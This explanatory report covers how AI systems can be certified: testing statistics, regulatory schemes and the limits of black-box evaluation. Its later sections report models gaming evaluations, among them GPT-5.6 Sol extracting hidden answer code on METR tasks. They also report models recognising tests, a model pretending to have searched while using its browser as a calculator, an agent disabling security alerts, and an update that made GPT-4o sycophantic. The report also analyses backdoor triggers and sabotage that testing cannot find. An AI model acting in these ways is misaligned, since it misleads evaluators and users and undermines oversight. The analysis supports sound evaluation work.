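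Certifying how an organisation manages its AI can give false assurance about its products. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management, because it keeps a register of risks and trains its staff, even though the automatic brake it sells fails to recognise children. The certificate misleads only people who think it covers the brake, but buyers are likely to think so.

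Autischer and colleagues tried a documentation-based assessment themselves, using the AI Assessment Catalogue of the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation. The assessor first defines the system and its life cycle, then rates the risk in each of six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area with a significant risk, the assessor answers questions about objectives, criteria and measures. Finally, the assessor considers conflicts between the areas.

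The system they chose recognises emotions for RIOT, an art installation that shows a film whose story changes with the viewer's facial expressions. Its network has only about 15,600 parameters and the code is open, so neither size nor secrecy should have been an obstacle. They examined two of the four areas with medium risk and still couldn't reach a positive result. They found that the system could be certified for reliability if someone improved its testing and documentation, but that certifying it for fairness would take much more work, because its makers had defined neither a measure of fairness nor the groups to compare.

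Most of the difficulty came from missing information. The developers had stopped working on the system years before. Although the lead developer answered questions, the assessors still had to assume which version of the model the installation used and which emotions it recognised. In a normal certification, the developer would fix the faults and resubmit, but here the assessors had no team to send their findings to, so the system could only pass or fail as it stood. The catalogue was also slow to use, repeated some questions almost word for word, and gave little guidance on how to answer them.

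Some of this supports Nessler and colleagues. The catalogue deals with code only through its documentation, and Autischer and colleagues think that documentation alone might be enough for a certificate. In this trial, though, reviewing the paperwork revealed the lack of any fairness measure rather than giving false assurance, and without such a measure nobody could have run a statistical test either. The trial covered a single abandoned art project, so it is weak evidence of how assessments go when a company is paying for them. Autischer and colleagues wanted to use TÜV AUSTRIA's more technical catalogue, but it is not public, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

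### Certifying a construction-site detector

Researchers at Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX have tried to connect certification paperwork to measurements. In their scheme, each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical test. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues work through two objectives for a hypothetical product that recognises vehicles on construction sites.

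The first objective requires the applicant to define suitable performance metrics, state the expected performance and justify the choice. The researchers trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on a set of 12,963 public images of seven types of vehicle, after setting aside 5 per cent of them, about 650, for the final test. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the vehicles present that it finds.

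| Vehicle | Examples in all images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump truck | 3,470 | 85% | 62% |
| Loader | 2,799 | 95% | 85% |
| Excavator | 3,793 | 94% | 85% |
| Roller | 2,843 | 85% | 95% |
| Mobile crane | 456 | 75% | 59% |
| Bulldozer | 918 | 89% | 97% |
| Grader | 787 | 87% | 96% |

Billeter and colleagues aimed for an average precision above 90 per cent, a threshold they say they set arbitrarily. They trained the model until it passed this mark on a separate set of validation images. On the test images, the seven figures average about 87 per cent, short of the goal. The gap illustrates the rule about secrecy. Scores on images that influenced the training tend to be too high, and the researchers had used the validation images to decide when to stop.

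Precision may also be the wrong metric to set a goal for. It matters if the detector counts vehicles for a rental bill, because false reports cost money. But a detector that warns workers about approaching machines needs high recall, and this one misses about two in five dump trucks and mobile cranes. The figure for cranes is itself uncertain, because the test images contain only about 23 of them. A risk analysis for a particular use would have determined which metric to prioritize.

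The detector also has to put a box around each vehicle. Testers score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. If both are 10 by 10 and one is 2 units to the side, they share 80 and cover 120, which gives 0.67. To calculate mean average precision, a standard measure, testers can count a detection as correct at a score of 0.5, or average the results over stricter limits up to 0.95. A detector should do worse under the stricter limits. The published figures show this one doing better for six of the seven vehicles, so the figures are probably mislabelled. An independent evaluator would have good reason to ask for the raw results.

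The second objective requires the applicant to measure how much of the operational design domain the tests cover and to set target ranges. The researchers altered the images to imitate camera noise, blur and glare, and added fog, rain, snow, sand and dust at five strengths each. They report that these changes significantly affected performance, especially when combined, but they had not yet set any targets. Without targets, a certifier could not use the measured effects to decide whether the product passes.

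In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues report the same kind of test on a program that classifies images of skin lesions. With moderate camera noise, its average accuracy was 71.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 13 percentage points. With stronger noise and a change in brightness, the average fell only to 67.5 per cent, but the interval widened to plus or minus 35 points. The upper end of that interval is 102.5 per cent, which is impossible, so the interval is best read as a warning that performance had become erratic. The program's stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right.

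Neither example would satisfy Nessler and colleagues. The construction images come from public collections assembled by volunteers, and a random twentieth of such a collection is not a random sample from any real building site. Simulated snow can reveal a weakness, but a certifier would need real snow to know how much the weakness matters. Billeter and colleagues meant to demonstrate a workflow, and the example is useful for that because it shows which decisions are still missing.

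The scheme has grown since. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues list 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance, drawn from 38 standards, laws and guides. Human oversight has 62 objectives and safety has two, so the number of objectives doesn't measure how thoroughly the scheme treats a subject. A more practical addition is software that reruns the technical tests whenever the developer changes the model or its data. This could make renewal after an update much cheaper, provided the certifier supplies new test cases. Forster and colleagues say that fairness still lacks accepted metrics and that large language models will need new requirements and methods.

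### How the UN rules treat driverless cars

Regulators of driverless cars combine several methods instead of using one test. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for such cars on 24 June 2026. The rules are set out in two parallel texts. Under the UN Regulation, an authority approves a type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the regulation accept its approval. The Global Technical Regulation is a common text that countries can write into their own law, and it also suits American self-certification.

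According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the Global Technical Regulation, a manufacturer must run a safety management system and test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also present a safety case showing that the car can handle the whole task of driving, and must monitor and report on the cars after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, says the text took roughly ten years to finalise and does not set a single pass mark for performance.

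Apollo's crashes while merging show the strengths and limits of simulation, track tests and road tests. Researchers found the crashes in simulation by varying the distances between cars. But the simulation bypassed the cameras, so it could not have revealed a camera's failure to detect the approaching car. Track tests use real cameras and brakes, but each run takes time, and testers would probably have focused on tight merges, which Apollo passed. Road tests produce situations that nobody thought of, though a test driver might never encounter the kind of merge that made Apollo crash and could not repeat it exactly.

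An audit of the company might have found that the developers tested only the difficult merges, or that nobody investigated near misses, but it would not have found the fault itself. Although in-service reports cover far more driving than any test programme, they would have recorded the fault only after it had endangered people on a public road.

The audit has a large role in the new rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted them, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system. The audit provides evidence about process, which Nessler and colleagues rank below statistical testing. It suits software that changes often, because an authority can examine how the company decides that an update is safe. But without a common pass mark, two authorities may judge similar safety cases differently, and a buyer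 can't easily compare the cars they approve.

The rules are also unfinished. As of June 2026, GlobalAutoRegs counts 92 proposed amendments to 88 existing vehicle regulations, part of adapting them to automated cars. It also mentions that urban shuttles and delivery robots may need their own categories. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation's advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, welcomes the rules as a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

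Driverless cars are a poor example of certification replacing design evidence. The rules don't require a proof about the network, but the manufacturer still has to explain in the safety case why the tests and the company's procedures justify release.

### Approvals that widen and narrow

A regulator can also begin with a small set of permitted uses and revise it as evidence comes in. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose certifying a system for specific uses in specific contexts. A drone might be allowed to deliver parcels in suburbs but not in city centres. They compare this gradual approach to how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then gradually extends the approval.

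Their method has three stages. In early-phase testing, developers use models and laboratory tests, partly before they have built anything. Transitional testing takes place in a controlled setting, such as a large industrial park, where testers put the system into difficult situations to find its limits. In confirmatory testing, the system works in its permitted contexts under heavy monitoring, which the regulator relaxes as results accumulate. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if something unexpected happens at any point.

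Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that has to land wherever it is when it loses its radio connection, which is dangerous if a delivery robot is on the same spot. On each step across a simplified map, the drone loses its connection with probability p₁. Once it is on the ground, it regains the connection with probability p₂. The requirement is

¬Crash U Goal

where U means "until", so the drone must reach its goal without having landed on the robot. At first the designers know little about the radio, so they assume that p₁ and p₂ are equal. A program then calculates the best flying strategy for each value and finds that the drone succeeds at least about 93 per cent of the time.

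Seven failures in a hundred would hardly satisfy a regulator, but the designers can also use the model to find improvements. Once tests reveal that the two probabilities differ, the designers can calculate which values are safe enough and, for example, permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb may meet this limit while a city, with its concrete buildings, does not. In the city, the company could fit a better radio or pay for more transmitters. It could also have the drone wait on rooftops and cross only when the way is clear, so that success no longer depends on the radio. The drone may wait a long time, though, so the designers would have to add its battery to the model.

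The certificate therefore has a limit that an inspector can check by measuring how often the signal drops along a route. The calculation is only as reliable as the map and the assumption that the robot moves at random. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that models differ from the world, and they use later testing to correct the model.

A harder problem is that pedestrians under a drone, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to bear the risk while the regulator learns. Widening approvals step by step limits how many people each mistake can affect, if the regulator is equally willing to narrow them. A company that has already bought a fleet of drones will resist having its approval narrowed.

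### Certifying what happens to people

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published in July 2026, proposes certifying the effects of a system in real use, because a system can pass every test and still do no good. For the X-ray program, a certifier would check both the share of images sorted correctly and whether patients received a diagnosis sooner. This could reveal harm that no test of the program would show, such as radiologists becoming less careful with the images it passed on to them.

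The argument for certification is partly economic. Buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims, so they discount both equally and the careful developer earns nothing for the extra expense. The economist George Akerlof described this as a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car. The paper compares ten existing instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels, and finds that none requires evidence of benefit. It rates only the Swiss Digital Trust Label as a strong signal to buyers.

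The proposed certificate would have tiers. Developers could reach the lowest with records that many already keep, such as evaluations, monitoring logs and incident reports, but would need increasingly strong evidence of benefit for the higher ones. The tiers are modeled on LEED, a rating for green buildings that awards points in several categories, so a building can make up for mediocre water use with good materials. The paper adds a minimum standard for risk because excellent documentation should not compensate for a car hitting pedestrians.

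Measuring outcomes is difficult even when everyone agrees on the goal. Diagnoses may become faster in the year a hospital installs the program partly because the hospital also hired two radiologists. To separate the effects, researchers could assign hospitals random start dates and compare those that have the program with those still waiting. The paper suggests graded levels of evidence, as in medicine, so that a developer could begin with weaker evidence. It is a position paper and reports no trial of the scheme.

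It proposes building certification into purchasing rules, investment checks and insurance prices, because buyers might otherwise ignore the certificate. SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customers' data, spread this way when large customers began to insist on independent proof of security. That precedent shows how a certificate can become common, but it isn't evidence that the certificate measures the right thing.

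The more serious weakness is that outcomes exist only after people have used a system, so they cannot justify its first release. The lowest tier has to rely on earlier tests and records, and Nessler and colleagues' objections apply to those unless someone has tested the system on random samples from a defined domain. Outcome data is also least useful for rare, very large harms. A model that helps millions of people could have an excellent record until someone first used it to help make a weapon, and a regulator could not responsibly wait for that.

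## How much reliability can testing establish?

A certificate for the chest X-ray program might require it to miss disease in at most one in 1,000 diseased patients. To check this by testing, the certifier must calculate how many images are enough. If every test case is an independent random draw from real use, the same calculation works for X-ray programs, cars and chatbots.

### The rule of three

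Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the certifier picks n large enough that a system at the limit would get through without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. Conversely, n tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

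Showing that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 tests. Showing that the X-ray program meets its limit of one in 1,000 takes 2,995, all on images of diseased patients. If one patient in ten is diseased, the certifier has to collect about 30,000 images and establish the correct diagnosis for each. Setting a separate limit for each group of patients multiplies the work again.

The 95 per cent figure means that a bad system would seldom pass, not that a system that passed is 95 per cent likely to be good. If a developer submits a hundred systems that each fail in just over 1 per cent of cases, about five will pass the 299 tests even though all hundred are bad.

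The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails in only one case in 1,000 has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 tests. The certifier can reduce this risk by allowing one failure in 473 tests, or two in 628. But they have to choose the number of tests and allowed failures in advance, because extending the test after every failure will let through more than 5 per cent of bad systems.

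### Deaths and injuries on the road

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith 2018), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the report's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

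Injuries are easier to measure because they are about 70 times as common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles, which would take about 65 days.

Waymo's robotaxis in American cities have now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the total at 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. If that is the only death, the 95 per cent upper limit is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles if it counts, which is well above the human rate, and 1.10 if it doesn't. A certifier therefore has to decide which deaths count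 before seeing the data. The national human rate is also a poor comparison for cars that work in cities. Clubic says that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on serious injuries is much better. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on Waymo's rate is about 13 per cent of the human rate, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

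The remaining doubts are mostly about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo calculates the human figures itself, and for injury crashes it applies a 32 per cent correction because drivers do not report every minor collision. The gap would still be large without it. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered 50 million of the miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, though, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

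Like all outcome data, Waymo's record came too late to justify the first release. It also spans years and combines different versions of the software, so not all of it applies to the current product.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Showing that a system meets Sifakis's target of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour takes about 300 million failure-free hours of testing, by the rule of three. This would take one machine 34,000 years, or 10,000 machines running day and night almost three and a half years. Nobody could change the software during that time.

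Engineers knew about this problem long before neural networks became common. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

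Testing can still take impractically long even if developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time.

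Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under a standard statistical model, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of another billion.

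Littlewood and Strigini explain why such targets are so strict. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Nobody has shown by testing that an airliner's software achieves a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini complained that aviation's guidelines avoided the problem by asking for good practice instead of a measured failure rate. They thought good practice provided far less assurance than was needed.

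Faster computers have since made long tests more practical. 10,000 processors that each simulate driving at ten times real speed could cover 300 million hours in 125 days. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that simulation has eased this constraint, but add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the results is correct. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something that makes the car crash, no number of simulated hours can make an assessor more than 98 per cent sure that the car would avoid that crash. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because the evidence engineers can collect varies so much between systems.

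### What prior evidence is worth

Assessors usually begin with some opinion of a system's reliability, based for example on a proof about part of it or years of experience with an earlier version. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior opinion with test results, but Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 model shows that the conclusion may depend mostly on the prior opinion. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one simple version of the model, the assessor must have believed before the test that it had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours.

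A good record with other products is only limited evidence that the next one will be reliable. If a company has used the same method for ten projects and all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project an 11/12 chance of success, assuming the projects are comparable and the assessor began with no opinion about the method. The remaining 1/12 chance of failure is far too high for an aircraft.

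Conservative Bayesian inference is a more cautious way to use prior evidence. Instead of giving a probability for every possible failure rate, assessors state only what they can defend and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a system has no dangerous faults at all. The conservative assumption is that otherwise its failure rate is just above the limit p, because such a system is harder to catch than a worse one. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

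θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

With θ = 0.9, this reaches 95 per cent after about 0.75/p tests. For a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, that is 75 million hours instead of 300 million, but still more than 8,000 machine-years. With θ = 0.5, the requirement is 294 million hours, so the assessor saves almost nothing. The result is still more informative than the rule of three, because the 95 per cent is now a probability that this particular system meets the limit.

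A strong prior opinion is more useful for a modest question, such as whether the system will run without failure for as long again as it has been tested. With no prior opinion, the chance of a failure in that period is 50 per cent. With θ = 0.9, it is at most 2.6 per cent, whatever the failure rate of a faulty system would be. Before the test, it could have been as high as 10 per cent, so the test also helps. A regulator could use this to widen an approval in steps, each about as long as all previous use combined.

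An assessor can seldom justify such a high θ for a neural network. A network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, for example, almost certainly makes some dangerous mistakes, so its θ is close to zero. If θ is exactly zero, the formula gives zero however many tests the network passes. The assessor could instead start from a belief that the failure rate is well below the limit, but would have to justify that belief. A previous version's record is weak support if retraining has changed the network in unknown ways.

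A small, verified guard is a better candidate. Suppose 2,995 tests without a failure support a limit of one dangerous mistake in 1,000 cases for a network, and an assessor is 99 per cent sure that its guard has no faults. Even if a faulty guard would fail every time the network does, the probability of an accident in a given case is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This assumes that the assessor's doubt about the guard is independent of how often the network fails. The 1 per cent doubt is about the design, which every car shares, so if the guard is faulty, the whole fleet may have accidents in one case in 1,000.

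### When the tests do not come from real use

All these calculations assume that the tests are random draws from real use, which Nessler and colleagues make a condition of certification. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines what evaluators can learn without this assumption.

The argument compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, called the trigger. Trigger inputs make up a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of real use. On each trigger input, the unsafe model does extra harm L, on a scale from 0 to 1, so its risk in use is at least δL higher than the safe model's.

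The probability that m random tests include no trigger input is (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case both models produce the same results, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate, which must be wrong for at least one. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the models is no less than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If mε is at most 1/6, the second factor is at least 5/6 and the error is at least (5/24)δL. This bound could be doubled. The two true risks are at least δL apart, so the errors of any single estimate against them add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2.

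Suppose the trigger appears in one test in a million but in 1 per cent of real use, always causes harm and is the only source of harm. If the evaluator runs 100,000 tests, mε is 0.1, and the evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the trigger. If the tests were drawn from real use, 100,000 without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.003 per cent, but the true rate is 1 per cent, more than 300 times as high. Srivastava's bound on the error is about 0.2 percentage points.

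The evaluator would need about 3 million tests from the same source to find this trigger with 95 per cent probability, but only 299 if the tests came from real use.

A trigger can be ordinary. One of Srivastava's examples is a car that was tested very little in snow and then bought by someone who encounters snow on nearly every trip. Testers can deal with snow because they know about it and can test it separately. The bound matters more for conditions nobody has thought of, and for models that recognise tests, where the trigger is any sign of real use.

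### How far the theorems reach

The paper is a preprint by one author, and some of its results deserve more confidence than others. The bound for random tests is easy to check and appears sound. But Srivastava constructs worst-case models and says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The unsafe model has to show no sign of the problem outside the trigger, whereas a real car that fails in heavy snow may also drive a little worse in light snow, which a careful tester could notice.

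Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results. If the trigger inputs are scattered at random, no strategy improves the odds of hitting one, and the error is at least 7εL/32 when mε is at most 1/8. But this bound depends on the trigger's frequency ε, not its frequency in real use. When ε is one in a million, the bound is only about 0.00002 percentage points, which hardly matters to a certifier. It does not show that adaptive testing would miss a risk that is common in use.

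Another theorem covers deliberate sabotage. A saboteur can build a cryptographic check into a model so that the model misbehaves only when an input includes a code that people without a secret key can't feasibly produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of black-box testing will reveal the sabotage. The theorem assumes that evaluators can't run the check themselves to make a matching code, and someone with the key has to supply codes after release to trigger the misbehavior. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a compromised supplier than to an ordinary training mistake.

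For evaluators with white-box access, Srivastava proposes a probe that detects from the model's internals when the trigger is active. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the trigger is active and when it is not, the evaluator needs about 1.5 million samples under the paper's formula to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. The evaluator also has to know the probe's accuracy already and have samples from deployment. But an evaluator with deployment samples could judge the outputs directly, and would need only about 18,400 cases under the same statistical inequality that the paper uses.

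The white-box result also appears to contain a mistake. If a trigger occurs in 1 per cent of use and causes all the harm, the true risk is 1 per cent. With the same probe, the paper's correction for the probe's errors gives about minus 0.8 per cent, even with unlimited data, because it leaves out how many cases the probe puts in each group. The proof also includes leftover drafting in which Srivastava rejects an earlier version of the formula. Certifiers should not rely on this result until someone corrects it, although a probe may still help them decide where to test.

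### Targets that a scenario test can support

According to the same paper, if the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the tests and real use, the failure rate in use can exceed the rate in the tests by at most τ. This helps to show which targets are realistic, because if τ is as large as the limit on the failure rate, a system that just meets the limit in tests could fail twice as often in use.

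| Limit on failures | Tests needed without a failure | Mismatch that could double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 0.000001% |

If a radiologist needs a minute to judge each image, 2,995 images take about 50 hours and 3 million take 50,000. Automating the judging would save this time but wouldn't fix a mismatch between the test images and those the program sees in use. Suppose a hospital installs a new X-ray machine, and the program misses disease in every diseased patient examined on it. If those patients are 1 per cent of all diseased patients, a program that had just met a limit of one missed case in 1,000 would now miss about 11 in 1,000.

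As a rough guide, scenario tests can support a claim that a system fails at most about once in 1,000 uses if experts judge the results. They might support a claim of one failure in 10,000 if a machine can judge the results and the operator tightly controls the conditions of use. For lower failure rates, small differences between the tests and real use matter more than the number of tests.

Whether a failure rate of one in 10,000 is good enough depends on how much harm a failure causes and how often people use the system. Infobae reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid trips a week. At one failure in 10,000 trips, it would have more than 50 failures a week, which may be tolerable if the car stops at the wrong door but not if it hits someone.

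Engineers can also design systems so that a critical component is rarely needed. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. If a reactor needs its emergency shutdown once in 10,000 hours, and the shutdown fails once in 10,000 demands, a needed shutdown will fail about once in 100 million hours. About 30,000 simulated emergencies can support the claimed failure rate for the shutdown, provided they resemble real ones.

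This is harder to do with a backup for a neural network that drives a car. The backup's tests should be a random sample of the moments when the network makes a dangerous mistake. If the network makes one such mistake every 10,000 hours, testers will get only about three examples from 30,000 hours of driving and will have to invent the rest.

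## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

A certificate for a defined scenario is a forecast that, after approval, a system will meet conditions similar to those stated for the test and respond to them in the same way. For general-purpose models, such forecasts are often poor, a problem known as the evaluation gap. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded in February 2026 that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. A forecast can also fail because people find new uses for a product or because the product changes.

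### Uses that nobody listed

The maker of the chest X-ray program can name the machines, patients and hospitals it is meant for. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. An operational design domain for such a model would have to list every task people might give it, and people keep coming up with new ones.

Suppose a certifier wants to test a model on every combination of 50 tasks, 20 kinds of user and 10 sets of tools. Checking that the model fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 tests for each of the 10,000 combinations, or about 30 million in total. The certifier could instead test one random sample of everything people do with the model, but the model could fail every time in a rare use, such as calculating drug doses for newborn babies, with little effect on the average.

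A model that handles the listed uses may not be reliable for similar ones. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". In early 2026 these systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors during long tasks. This gives some support to Sifakis's claim that success on a hard problem does not guarantee success on an easier one, although newer models may have different weak points.

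Failures can also come from an unforeseen combination of ordinary circumstances. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent inside OpenAI that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to apply to the alerts too. To catch this in advance, a tester would have had to think of combining that instruction with those alerts and the agent's permission to change them.

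A product built on a general-purpose model can have a domain even if the model has none. A company that uses a model to check invoices decides who will use it, for what purpose and with what oversight. It can't control what suppliers write on their invoices, but it can limit the model to two outputs, "pay" and "ask a person". A certifier can then sample real invoices and say exactly what counts as an error. The certificate would not be evidence of how well the same model performs as a legal adviser.

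### Change after approval

An update can make a model worse. OpenAI had to withdraw one that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Evaluators may also test a different version from the one people receive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model, which was stronger at AI research than the released version. Those tests probably overstated the released model's abilities, but a late change to another model could make it more dangerous.

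New tools also make new faults possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Tests without a browser could not have revealed this.

A product can change while its model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, measured misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, though the largest variations were between models. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions it gave the models during this time, so users' habits were not the only cause.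 A certificate tied to the model's name would have stayed valid while the rate of misbehaviour changed.

A change in what users ask can greatly alter a system's failure rate, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a tax chatbot gets 5 per cent of questions about foreign income wrong and 0.1 per cent of other questions. If more expatriates start using the chatbot, and the share of questions about foreign income rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the overall failure rate rises from about 0.15 to 1.08 per cent.

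### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test score means little if the system did not do the task the testers had in mind. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and then calculates the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time.

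METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts.

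| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems.

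The cheating is itself evidence for a certifier, because real work offers shortcuts too. METR found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, but warned that if a future model showed less of it, the model might only have become better at avoiding detection, and that tests before release could not rule this out.

Some later models have cheated less often in tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was also among the models that cheated least. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. The low rates are weaker evidence about real use if the models recognised the scenarios as tests.

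### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in 12 models. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone needed the answer for a practical purpose. A record's score was the share of the model's replies that pointed to a test. A model's result was the probability that it scored a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The results ranged from 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

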